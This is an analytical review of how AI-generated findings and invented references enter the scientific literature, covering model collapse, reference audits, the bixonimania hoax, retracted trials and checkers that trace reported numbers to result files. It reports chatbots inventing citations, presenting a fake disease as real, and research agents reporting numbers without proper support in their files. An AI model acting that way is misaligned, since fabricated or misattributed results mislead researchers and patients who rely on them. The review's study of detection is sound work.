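Generated data can improve a model when something outside the model selects or corrects it. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, express this as a limit:

information the model gains about the world ≤ information in its data + information an outside signal adds beyond the data

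In mathematics, the outside signal can be a program that checks proofs, and in software it can be a set of tests, which is why models have improved so much at both by training on their own attempts. For mindfulness breaks, the equivalent signal is the exam scores of students who did and did not take the break.

Without such a signal, a loop can go wrong even when each step looks reasonable. Li and colleagues took a model that judged other models' answers and repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the model rejected more and more of them, and eventually nearly all.

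ExAtlas checks its language model's proposals independently of that model, by testing whether the target has become composable. But the test uses only the descriptions, so it can show that D is in a useful place but provides no information about D's effect.

These limits concern how much information there is, not how easily people can use it. The articles Swanson collected already implied that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's disease, and pointing this out was valuable even though it added no new observation. Similarly, the description of a bridge experiment can be useful if it shows that three groups of researchers have been studying closely related questions, whatever the experiment would find.

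### Generated results as a prior belief

Generated results can also bring an estimate closer to the truth without adding information. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares this benefit to shrinkage, in which a statistician pulls a noisy estimate towards a more typical value. This introduces bias but can reduce the average error if the typical value is well chosen.

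Dale and colleagues therefore treat generated data as a way of adding prior knowledge. In the meta-analysis above, the four invented studies change the average exactly as much as a prior belief that the effect is 0.12, with a standard error of 0.04. There is nothing wrong with holding that belief, and if the researcher states it, a reader can ask what it is based on and recalculate the result without it. But if the researcher presents it as four studies, it looks to the reader like data from 2,500 students.

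The generator's past errors are a rough guide to how strongly to believe its predictions. ExAtlas's predictions for education studies had an average squared error of 0.431. By the usual rule, a single prediction has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.431, or about 2.3, compared with 100 for each real study. Adding a prediction of 0.40 with that weight leaves the average at 0.05. An analyst could honestly include predictions with this weight, but at their present accuracy they would hardly affect the average of five studies of this size.

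### Does a convincing proposal count for anything?

Since raters found ExAtlas's bridge experiments plausible, someone might treat plausibility itself as weak evidence that the relationships are real. Kamitani and Shirakawa explain when this is justified. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

probability of a convincing output if the claim is true ÷ probability of a convincing output if the claim is false

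Suppose that 30% of proposed relationships are real, and that a model writes a convincing proposal for 90% of the real ones and 85% of the others. The ratio of those two rates is 1.06, so a convincing proposal raises the chance that the relationship is real from 30% to 31%. Better writing doesn't help, because it makes the false proposals more convincing too. Nobody has measured this ratio for bridge experiments, but models train on what people find plausible, so there is little reason to expect it to be high.

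Detail can also make a correct guess look more impressive than it is. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term "phantom evidence" for the gap between the number of outputs an observer imagines were possible and the much smaller number a system would produce. A bridge experiment may specify the breathing exercise, the quiz and the students, but its prediction is usually only that the effect is positive or negative, so a model that gets it right has picked one of two answers.

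Simulated data that look realistic have the same problem. According to *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), the settings that make simulated answers most like human ones do not give the smallest errors in estimated treatment effects, and tuning a simulation for realism can make those errors larger.

### The null result gap

Generated findings would enter a literature that already contains too many positive results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes this with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan uses shares of 92% and 36%, which give a gap of 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan presents all three as rough figures, and they depend heavily on the replication rate. If half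 of findings replicate, as in the more recent project that Aarhus University reported, the psychology gap would be 0.42.

A pipeline can reproduce this gap even when every study it cites is real. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use. Many early papers supported the theory, but a large replication across many laboratories found little sign of the effect. A system that retrieves only the early papers could propose a new self-control programme with a long list of real references.

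Chauhan also argues that AI pipelines widen the gap in three stages. A literature search on a hypothesis finds supporting papers more easily than null results, a language model turns mixed evidence into a tidy story, and an automated reviewer favors confident claims. Chauhan gives the stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to an "amplification index" of 2.18.

The multipliers are assumptions. The first is loosely based on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, but that selection happens before any AI system searches the literature and is part of what created the gap. The second is based on language models' tendency to overgeneralise when they summarise research, which is related to, but not the same as, favouring positive results. The third comes partly from findings that a model used as a judge favours whichever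 answer it reads first, which is unrelated to whether a result is positive. Chauhan also defines every multiplier as at least 1, so the index can never show a pipeline reducing the gap, even one that searches specifically for failed replications.

The index also has two incompatible definitions. Chauhan first defines it as the product of the three multipliers, which is 2.18, but then multiplies that product by the psychology gap of 0.56 and gives the index as 1.22. With Chauhan's more cautious multipliers, the first definition gives 1.52 and the second gives 0.85.

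Neither figure can apply to the gap itself. If 36% of findings are true, the gap can't exceed 0.64, even if every finding in the literature were presented as a success. The gap is already 0.56, so it could grow by a factor of at most 1.14. Multiplying the odds of a positive finding by 2.18 keeps the share of positive findings below 100%. That share would rise from 92% to about 96%, and the gap would rise to 0.60.

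Chauhan acknowledges that nobody has measured the multipliers in a working system and considers only the qualitative argument robust. That argument is reasonable, and a simple mixture of existing and generated findings expresses it better than a product of multipliers. Suppose an archive has 100 findings, of which 92 are presented as positive and 36 are true. Someone adds 100 generated findings, all presented as positive, of which 30 are true. Now 96% of the archive is presented as positive and 33% is true, so the gap between the two has grown from 56 to 63 percentage points. The figure of 30 is made up, but researchers could replace it with a measured one by running a random sample of the bridge experiments.

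Two of the failures Chauhan describes would make the added findings hard to remove. In "ghost evidence accumulation", several systems draw on the same biased literature, reach the same false conclusion and cite one another as independent support. In "replication laundering", one system repeats another's claim, and the repetition comes to look like a replication. In both cases, the number of supporting papers grows without anyone running an experiment. Chauhan offers structural arguments for replication laundering rather than direct evidence.

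### Training new models on generated findings

Published findings also become training data, so errors can pass from one model to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output get worse. Rare cases disappear first. If 1% of studies find that a treatment does harm, a random sample of 100 studies will include none of them 37% of the time. A model trained only on such a sample has no examples of harm to learn from, and neither do the models trained on its output.

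The outcome depends on whether the original data stay in the training set. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, each model learning partly or wholly from its predecessors' stories. When new stories replaced the old ones, the models' errors grew with each generation. When new stories were added to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. (The original stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data, whoever wrote them.)

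Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast for models that generate molecular structures. Image models still got slowly worse when data accumulated, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. They got worse much faster when data were replaced.

They also explain the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. If each generation of data replaces the last, every round adds about the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the error it adds shrinks with the square of the number of rounds. The total error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65.

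Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a case closer to a literature in which nobody labels generated findings. Their model estimates the average and spread of a bell curve. In each round it receives a new batch of unlabeled data, some real and some drawn from its current estimate. They prove that the estimate still approaches the true values as long as a fixed share of each batch is real, however small. But the estimate improves much more slowly once more than half of each batch is generated.

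| Share of each new batch that is generated | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | about 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times as much |
| 90% | 32 times as much |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times as much |

In one set of simulations with 90% to 95% generated data and a million data points, removing all the generated points would have helped about as much as collecting a thousand times more real data. An experiment with an image generator mostly agreed with the theory, but when a large share of the images was generated, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

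These results are encouraging for training, but they assume that the generated data have no consistent bias. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, each generated value is as likely to be too high as too low compared with the current estimate. Bridge experiments may well lean in one direction, since their prompt leaves no room for a null result. Suppose generated findings are on average 0.05 higher than the current average effect in the archive, and they make up a share g of all new findings. The average stops moving when new findings match it, which happens at

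true effect + 0.05 × g ÷ (1 − g)

If half of the new findings are generated, the average ends up 0.05 too high. If 90% are, it eventually ends up 0.45 too high, and collecting more data in the same proportions will not correct the error.

Unlabeled generated data would also make such a bias harder to measure. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) considers what would happen if researchers republished simulated survey answers as human ones. Later models would train on them, and the human data used to check those models would contain simulated answers too. Corrections that combine a large simulation with a small human sample depend on that sample coming from people. If half the sample came from a similar model, the simulation's error would appear roughly half as large as it is, and the correction would remove only that half.

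## How much invented material is already in the published literature, and what has it done?

Nobody knows how many invented results journals have published. Invented references are easier to count, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. By 2025, authors were adding more than 100,000 invented references a year. The clearest examples of harm from false results involve trials that people made up or misreported, mostly before language models could write papers.

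### References to papers that do not exist

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host work that usually hasn't been peer reviewed yet, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in a large index of scholarly work and found 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were probably not academic papers and corrected titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of these. Even in papers from before ChatGPT, a few references remained unmatched because of formatting errors or obscure sources. The unmatched share stayed about level until late 2022 and then rose, and the researchers count only the rise as invented references. The method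 therefore gives the total number of invented references in each collection but can't identify which ones they are.

| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedicine) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

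If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. SSRN's rate, about one invented reference in 52, is the most relevant to a system like ExAtlas, because many social scientists post their work there.

Most of the fake references are scattered through papers whose other references are real, so a few careless authors can't account for the rise. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with some of their references unmatched, but no more than a tenth, grew by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.018 points.

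The estimate is probably too low, partly because Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so a fake reference counts as real once enough authors have copied it from one another. Google Scholar also has a growing number of entries that exist only because somebody cited them and that lead to no publication. An author who looks up a fake reference may therefore find an entry that makes it look real.

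### A second count, and why it is so much lower

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published another audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. Of the papers with fake references, 91% had only one or two. In the worst example the team describes, a 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references they could check were fake. These fake references listed real urologists as authors and fitted the article's narrow subject.

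Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fake reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Lin's interview with Topaz, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), makes clear that the letter's other figures, 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026, count fake references rather than affected papers. The 2026 count is higher than the number of affected papers, about 36 per 10,000, because some papers have several fake references.

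Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is far higher. The PubMed Central papers in their sample had 51 references on average, so a rate of 0.27% comes to about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the 51.3 per 10,000 that Topaz and colleagues found at the end of 2025.

Most of this gap probably comes from which references the two teams could check. Topaz and colleagues checked only those with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists, which excluded 23% of the references (HealthDay, 2026). Because an article that doesn't exist has no such number, their system could catch a fake only if it came with a wrong one, and most fakes were probably among the excluded references. The team also estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were fake but, as Practical Neurology notes, did not estimate how many fakes they missed.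 Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors now cite more real sources that the indexes lack, but that change would have to be large and sudden. Both audits found that the steepest rise started in mid-2024.

### Did language models write them?

The timing is consistent with language models being the cause, since an article written with ChatGPT in 2023 would often have reached readers in 2024. But Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't establish the cause. Paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, may have become more active, and journal indexing has changed.

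Other evidence makes it likely that language models caused most of the increase. On arXiv, fields in which more abstracts show signs of AI-assisted writing also have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship holds for individual papers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) checked the proceedings of four supercomputing conferences. It found no references to missing papers in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers, though some were reworded titles of real work. All four conferences required authors to disclose any use of AI, but none of the papers disclosed using it for references.

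Topaz told Lin about one clear case. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every reference, knowing that chatbots invent them. Topaz still missed one fake, which the journal's editor caught. The experience prompted the audit.

Zhao and colleagues saw no levelling off in invented references by August 2025, and the rate Topaz and colleagues measured was still rising in early 2026, although papers published then may have been written with older models. Bienz and colleagues expect entirely invented references to disappear as models improve, because they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one. But they also found a case that better models would not necessarily prevent. One of the missing papers turned up on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a manuscript, with empty figures and bullet points instead of paragraphs. It was uploaded on the day of the citing paper's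 submission deadline, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers. It isn't clear who uploaded the paper or why, but a fake reference is harder to recognise when it leads to a text of some kind.

### Who gets the credit

Invented references can credit real researchers with papers they didn't write. In arXiv papers, Zhao and colleagues found that the authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in other references to match a real publication record, so many of the names are probably invented too. Those who did match a real researcher had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names, though Zhao and colleagues call the gender evidence only suggestive.

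The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues think language models probably suggested many of these too, which would mean the shift in credit extends well beyond the fake references. Another possible explanation is that newcomers may cite the best-known names in a field with or without a chatbot. People who cite papers that cannot be found tend to be newcomers, and on arXiv the senior authors on their papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers.

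Invented references seldom disappear after they enter a paper. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles when Topaz and colleagues did their audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

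### Why a false result is worse, and harder to count

Citing a nonexistent paper does less damage than publishing an invented result. If an author cites a nonexistent paper for the claim that breathing exercises calm students, the claim may still be true, and a reader who looks up the reference won't find it. A meta-analyst also has no effect size to extract unless the paper exists. When a published paper contains an invented result, a meta-analyst can include its effect size, and a reader who checks the reference will find that number in the paper.

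Invented references can still mislead people who don't try to look them up. The University of Eastern Finland reports that other articles have already cited some of the fakes, and that fakes also appear in systematic reviews, the structured research summaries that doctors rely on. Topaz told Lin that the team had not followed patients and could not say whether anyone had been harmed.

Counting false results is much harder because no index lists the experiments that somebody really ran. To check a result, an auditor needs the underlying data, which authors often don't share. Zhao and colleagues' method wouldn't help either. It works because the share of unmatched references was small and steady before language models, so an increase stands out. In the social and behavioural sciences, about half of retested findings had already failed to replicate for reasons unrelated to AI, so even thousands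 of generated findings could be hard to detect against such a high and uncertain baseline.

Retractions give a rough count, but it depends on how hard people look. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary in the BMJ group's journals, describes them as the tip of a much larger iceberg. Some authors also cite a real paper for something it doesn't show. Zhao and colleagues believe that this is more common than citing one that doesn't exist, and reliable ways to detect it are still in development.

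### Real data, mass-produced findings

A finding can be false even when all the data behind it are real. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (2025), Suchak and colleagues searched for papers that used NHANES data to link one factor, such as a nutrient, to one health condition. NHANES is a US government survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download its data. They found 341 such papers from the previous decade. About four a year were published from 2014 to 2021, but 190 were published in 2024 by 9 October.

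The survey's size makes it easy to find links that are due to chance. Suppose researchers test 20 nutrients against 10 illnesses, and none of the 200 pairs is truly related. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about ten pairs will look significant, and each could become a paper that reports a single test. Statisticians can correct for this only if they know how many tests there were. Suchak and colleagues found that the papers generally did not correct for this, and that some used only certain years or groups of people without a clear reason.

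They suspect that AI tools and paper mills account for much of the increase, since a language model can quickly write such a paper from a template. We can't tell from the numbers alone how many of the papers were written with AI. Unlike generated findings, these papers use real measurements of nutrients and illnesses. But they could do similar damage in an archive, especially if a system treated their correlations as treatment effects, even though nobody assigned the nutrients at random.

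### A disease invented as a test

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, explains how she invented a disease in early 2024 to show students how information gets into language models. The disease, "bixonimania", supposedly turned the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Her team described it in two blog posts and in two research reports on a preprint server, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed.

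One of the reports, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial that nobody ran. Fifty people supposedly spent up to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp for four weeks, and the pigment around their eyes supposedly increased by 15%, against less than 2% in the control group (p < 0.001). The report also contains many warnings. It calls the participants "made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding. The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Two of the references are papers on bixonimania from 2023, before the team had published the term.

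Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on a feature in *Nature*, reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini told users that blue light caused it. The fake trial did not go online until 6 May, so the April answers must have come from the blog posts or the other report. The short delay suggests that some chatbots found the material by searching the web, since training a new model on it would usually take longer.

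These answers don't show how often an ordinary user would have heard about bixonimania. Some were replies to questions that already contained the name. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after ruling out the more likely causes and being given the detail of long hours in front of a screen.

A peer-reviewed journal published a paper citing the fake trial in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. Patients with more severe circles spent more time looking at screens, and the paper concludes that screen time contributes to the condition. In the next sentence, it describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" linked to blue light and cites the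 fake trial. The measurements on the 250 patients don't depend on that trial. But the study had no control group and could not show that screens cause dark circles. A real randomised trial of blue light would have provided the kind of support that the conclusion lacked.

Both audits of invented references would have missed this citation. Zhao and colleagues looked for titles that don't exist, but this title belonged to a preprint that was online.

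The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. In the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editor-in-chief cites three irrelevant references, one of them to a "fictitious disease", and says that the journal no longer trusts the work. Banchhor and colleagues disagree with the decision. Eleven days later, the preprint server withdrew the fake trial, which had been online for 23 months. The server's notice, *Withdrawn*, gives fabricated content as the reason. The retraction and withdrawal came so close together, after such a long wait, that publicity about the hoax probably prompted them more than routine checks did.

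People, not a language model, invented this disease, but chatbots helped spread the false claim. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal citation made chatbots more likely to present the disease as real, which is plausible but hard to test without comparing their answers from before and after the citation appeared. It is also unknown whether Banchhor and colleagues found the trial through a chatbot or an ordinary search.

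### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Medicine has the best records of what happens after a bad result enters the literature, because systematic reviews list the trials they include and treatment guidelines cite the reviews. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used these records to follow 1,330 retracted randomised trials, 71% of which were retracted at least partly because of problems with the data.

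About a quarter of the retracted trials, 312 in all, supplied data to 4,095 meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews. Xu, Fan and colleagues reproduced 3,902 of these meta-analyses exactly, then removed the retracted trials and recalculated each average.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | All meta-analyses | Trials retracted for data problems | Trials retracted for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
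| Effect changed direction | 8.4% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% | 15.7% | 16.0% |
| Size of effect changed by more than half | 15.7% | 16.7% | 15.7% |

The last two columns show that removing trials with data problems changed the results at almost the same rate as removing other retracted trials. If false data were the main cause of the changes, the first rate should have been much higher. Many of the meta-analyses were small, and dropping any trial from a small meta-analysis can change the result. The table therefore shows how much the averages depended on retracted trials, which is worrying, but not how far false data had moved them. Removing a similar number of sound trials from each meta-analysis would have been a useful comparison.

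The effect of retracted trials is clearer in some reviews. One review compared two drugs for preventing nausea after surgery, droperidol and granisetron. Across all 19 trials, patients on droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea. Only three trials remained after the retracted ones were removed, and they showed no clear difference. False data can also hide an effect. In a comparison of two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, removing one retracted trial out of four turned an unclear result into a small, statistically clear difference in the number of egg-bearing follicles.

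Reviews whose conclusions changed substantially had supplied evidence to 157 guideline documents, but those guidelines did not necessarily give bad advice. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery, for example, drew on the droperidol review but did not use the comparison with granisetron. A 2019 Canadian guideline did advise against offering drugs of letrozole's type alone for unexplained infertility, citing no benefit over clomiphene. That advice may still be right, because more follicles don't necessarily lead to more births.

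Half of the trials stayed in the literature for more than 21 months before retraction, and a quarter for more than seven years. Retraction often didn't keep a trial out of later reviews, since 38% of the 847 reviews came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of their trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) cites an estimate that only 5% of reviews are corrected after a retraction.

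Language models did not produce most of this material. At least 427 of the trials date from 2010 or earlier, and Xu, Fan and colleagues did not look for AI-written ones among the rest. Their study shows how widely a bad result can spread when reviewers accept published numbers without checking them, and a generated result in the same format could spread the same way.

### The ivermectin trial

A single trial can matter a lot when people urgently want an answer. In November 2020 Elgazzar and colleagues posted a report of an Egyptian trial that tested ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, against COVID-19. The drug appeared to cut deaths by more than 90%. Many reviewers included the trial, among them Kory and colleagues, whose review favoured ivermectin. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, the trial supplied the largest group of hospital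 patients in that review and affected all of its meta-analyses.

The preprint server withdrew the report on 14 July 2021, eight months after posting it, because of plagiarism and anomalies in the data. *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), a later meta-analysis, separates the trials by quality. The risk ratio is the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it, so 1 means no effect. It was 0.08 in the suspect trial and 0.96 in the trials with a low risk of bias. Pooling those two figures, weighted by their precision, gives about 0.70, or 30% fewer deaths, although the better trials show almost no benefit. The meta-analysis attributes the apparent effect on survival largely to poor-quality studies.

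Cruciani and colleagues explain in a published *Correction* that when they submitted their own ivermectin review in August 2021, they did not know the server had withdrawn the trial the month before. They had, however, rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Other reviewers retracted their papers and prepared new versions without the trial. Kory and colleagues also repeated their analysis without it and reported that their conclusions hardly changed, but they had added data from three other studies without saying so, so readers could not tell how removing the trial alone had affected the result.

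The problem extended beyond the Egyptian trial. Meta-analysts generally assume that a trial's participants were real people. Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, an epidemiologist who investigated the ivermectin studies, told ScienceAlert that several potentially or definitely fraudulent trials had entered dozens of meta-analyses without anyone questioning them.

The trial appeared two years before ChatGPT, so it is evidence about how reviewers handle a false result, not about language models. Investigators could also examine the trial's data and find anomalies, whereas many generated findings would come with no data to examine. An example is a bare claim that breathing exercises raise quiz scores by 0.12 standard deviations.

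### Has anyone cited a bridge experiment as a result?

No one is known to have cited a generated bridge experiment as an observed result. This is only mildly reassuring, because ExAtlas dates from May 2026 and nobody appears to have published a systematic search for such citations.

The closest known case to someone citing one of ExAtlas's bridge experiments as a finding is Banchhor and colleagues' citation of the fake blue-light trial. Nobody had run that trial either, but its inventors wrote it up as a finished study, with participants and p-values, to see whether anyone would believe it. The bridge experiments come without results, so a reader is most likely to mistake one for a finding after someone has copied it elsewhere.

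If this did happen, the audits of references would not detect it. An author who wrote that breathing exercises improve quiz scores and cited Zhang and colleagues would be citing a real paper, and only someone who opened it would find that the claim was a proposal. The error would be even harder to trace if the proposal had entered another system's archive as a line of data. When journals retracted the trials that Xu, Fan and colleagues followed, they published notices that reviewers could find, but nobody would issue a notice for a line in a private archive.

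## Which checks can keep generated findings apart from observed ones?

The easiest check is to label every archive entry with the origin of its effect, but a label only records what somebody typed. Tracing a reported number to a results file shows that some computation produced it, but not that any people took part. Somebody has to run the experiment to find out whether, for example, a breathing exercise helps students, and that takes far more work than labelling or tracing.

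### Labelling archive entries

An archive can mark each effect as proposed, predicted, simulated or observed, and give weight only to observed effects. Under that rule, bridge experiment D could appear on ExAtlas's map as soon as a model described it, but its effect would stay blank. A target that needed D would have no estimate until somebody ran D. The system could then report the share of targets that observed experiments can already compose, and the share they could compose if people ran the proposed bridges.

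Observed and generated parts of an entry need separate labels. In ExAtlas's archives, for example, people measured the effects but o3 filled out the descriptions. The entry for a predicted effect should also list the experiments used to predict it, or a later user may count those experiments twice. If an estimate uses human data to correct a simulation, its standard error should reflect that correction, not the number of simulated participants.

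If only a database field marks a sentence as generated, that label is lost when someone copies the sentence into a paper. "Brief breathing exercises positively impact quiz scores" then looks like a finding. With no extra work, the model can write the proposal as "Do brief breathing exercises change quiz scores? (proposed, not run)", which keeps the label in the text that gets copied.

Labels also go out of date when journals retract papers. Chauhan cites a test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion, and not one report mentioned the problem. An archive should therefore look up each paper's status in a retraction database instead of relying on a model to know it. Chauhan proposes scoring AI systems on this:

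score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

Retractions are rare, so a system that ignored them would often score about 0.998. The score is informative only for topics with many retracted papers.

Chauhan also wants journals and conferences to require a "corpus card", a short statement of what an AI system could read. The card would give the share of null results in the collection, how the system handles retractions, and whether generated reports can enter the collection. In Chauhan's example of an imaginary chemistry system, generated reports stay out until a person has audited them. Keeping them out by default is safer than letting them in with a label, because software may ignore the label and misuse them. But an auditor who reads a bridge experiment can only confirm that it is a proposal, not turn it into a result.

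### What authors disclose

Labels depend on people filling them in honestly. Journals have relied on authors in the same way, and the results are poor.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added sections on AI and on authors' access to data in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). The AI section rules out AI tools as authors and requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit. According to *Fake papers, flawed research and AI* (Kovac, 2026), journals generally let authors polish their grammar with AI without mentioning it, but expect them to document more substantial uses.

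Few authors disclose that they used AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two studies of manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI. HKUST Library reports an analysis in which up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI use. A manual check of 200 of the papers found that only 1% disclosed it. Some of the undisclosed use may have been only for grammar, which many journals don't ask about, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. RheumNow notes that some authors keep quiet because they fear that editors will judge their work more harshly, and disclosure rules will not produce accurate labels if authors are worse off for following them.

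Even full compliance with AI disclosure rules would not help a meta-analyst much. In the JAMA Network manuscripts, the most common disclosed use was correcting or refining language (68%). A reader who knows that a chatbot improved the English still doesn't know who or what produced the effect size. On a more useful form, authors would state whether each main result came from people, simulated participants or a calculation.

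Authors who describe their use of AI often leave out how it might have affected the results. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 software engineering studies that used language models for 69 research tasks, including eight in which the model generated data. All but two studies named the model, but for 39 of the 69 tasks, the studies did not mention any way that using a model might have made the findings less valid.

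### Tracing a number to its source

When an author's files are available, software can check some claims without relying on the author's word. Simply searching the files for each number in the paper catches few unsupported numbers, because nearly any value turns up somewhere in an agent's files, including most misattributed ones. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, a plain search accepted 87% and 95% of the numbers that had no proper support.

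Their own checker also compares the words around a number. It takes about 160 characters of text around the number in the paper, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then finds every matching value in the result files and collects the words attached to each one, such as the name of the variable and the file. It ignores the agent's prose, notes and code, since a number typed there is no evidence that an experiment produced it. Each match gets a score:

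score = shared words ÷ (√(different words in the two sets together) × √(words around the number in the paper))

Suppose 16 different words surround a number in the paper and nine are attached to a matching value. If the two sets share four words, they contain 21 different words in all, and the score is 4 ÷ (4.58 × 4), or 0.22. If they share only one, the score is 0.05. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

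A wrong number could still pass if the files contain many similar values with similar names, so the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749. The best match in the files was 0.87487, under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than all the decoys, so the checker certified the reported value. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. But the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The human annotators agreed in both cases.

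Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared several methods on 211 numbers, of which the annotators had traced 158 to the right result.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Deliberately wrong numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 | 50 | 87% |
| Word score only | 95 | 8 | 19% |
| Word score and decoys | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as checker | about 150 | 19 | not tested |

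The checker's ability to reject misplaced numbers comes mostly from the word score. The decoys add little there, but they matter if an agent invents a number that happens to match something in the files. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same evidence as the annotators, accepted far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted more than a third of the unsupported ones. Of the 129 numbers not used to tune any method, the checker and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

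Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the full checker certified (92%) and 80 of the 126 that it did not (63%). The checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper, after adjusting for the samples, which deliberately included extra certified numbers. Treating uncertified numbers as false would therefore be wrong more often than not, and would mean accusing many honest authors.

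For the same reason, the checker is a doubtful way to compare agents. Across 99 papers, it certified an average of 76% of the numbers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% of those by each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable, because in the labelled samples the checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers, whether they came from GPT-5.6 Sol or from other agents. But they had picked those samples so that about 40% of the numbers from each paper were certified, which makes the recognition rates more similar. If the checker recognised only half of GPT-6 Astra's traceable numbers, it could have certified at most 50% of all its numbers, not 76%. Some agents probably just name their results in ways the checker recognises more easily.

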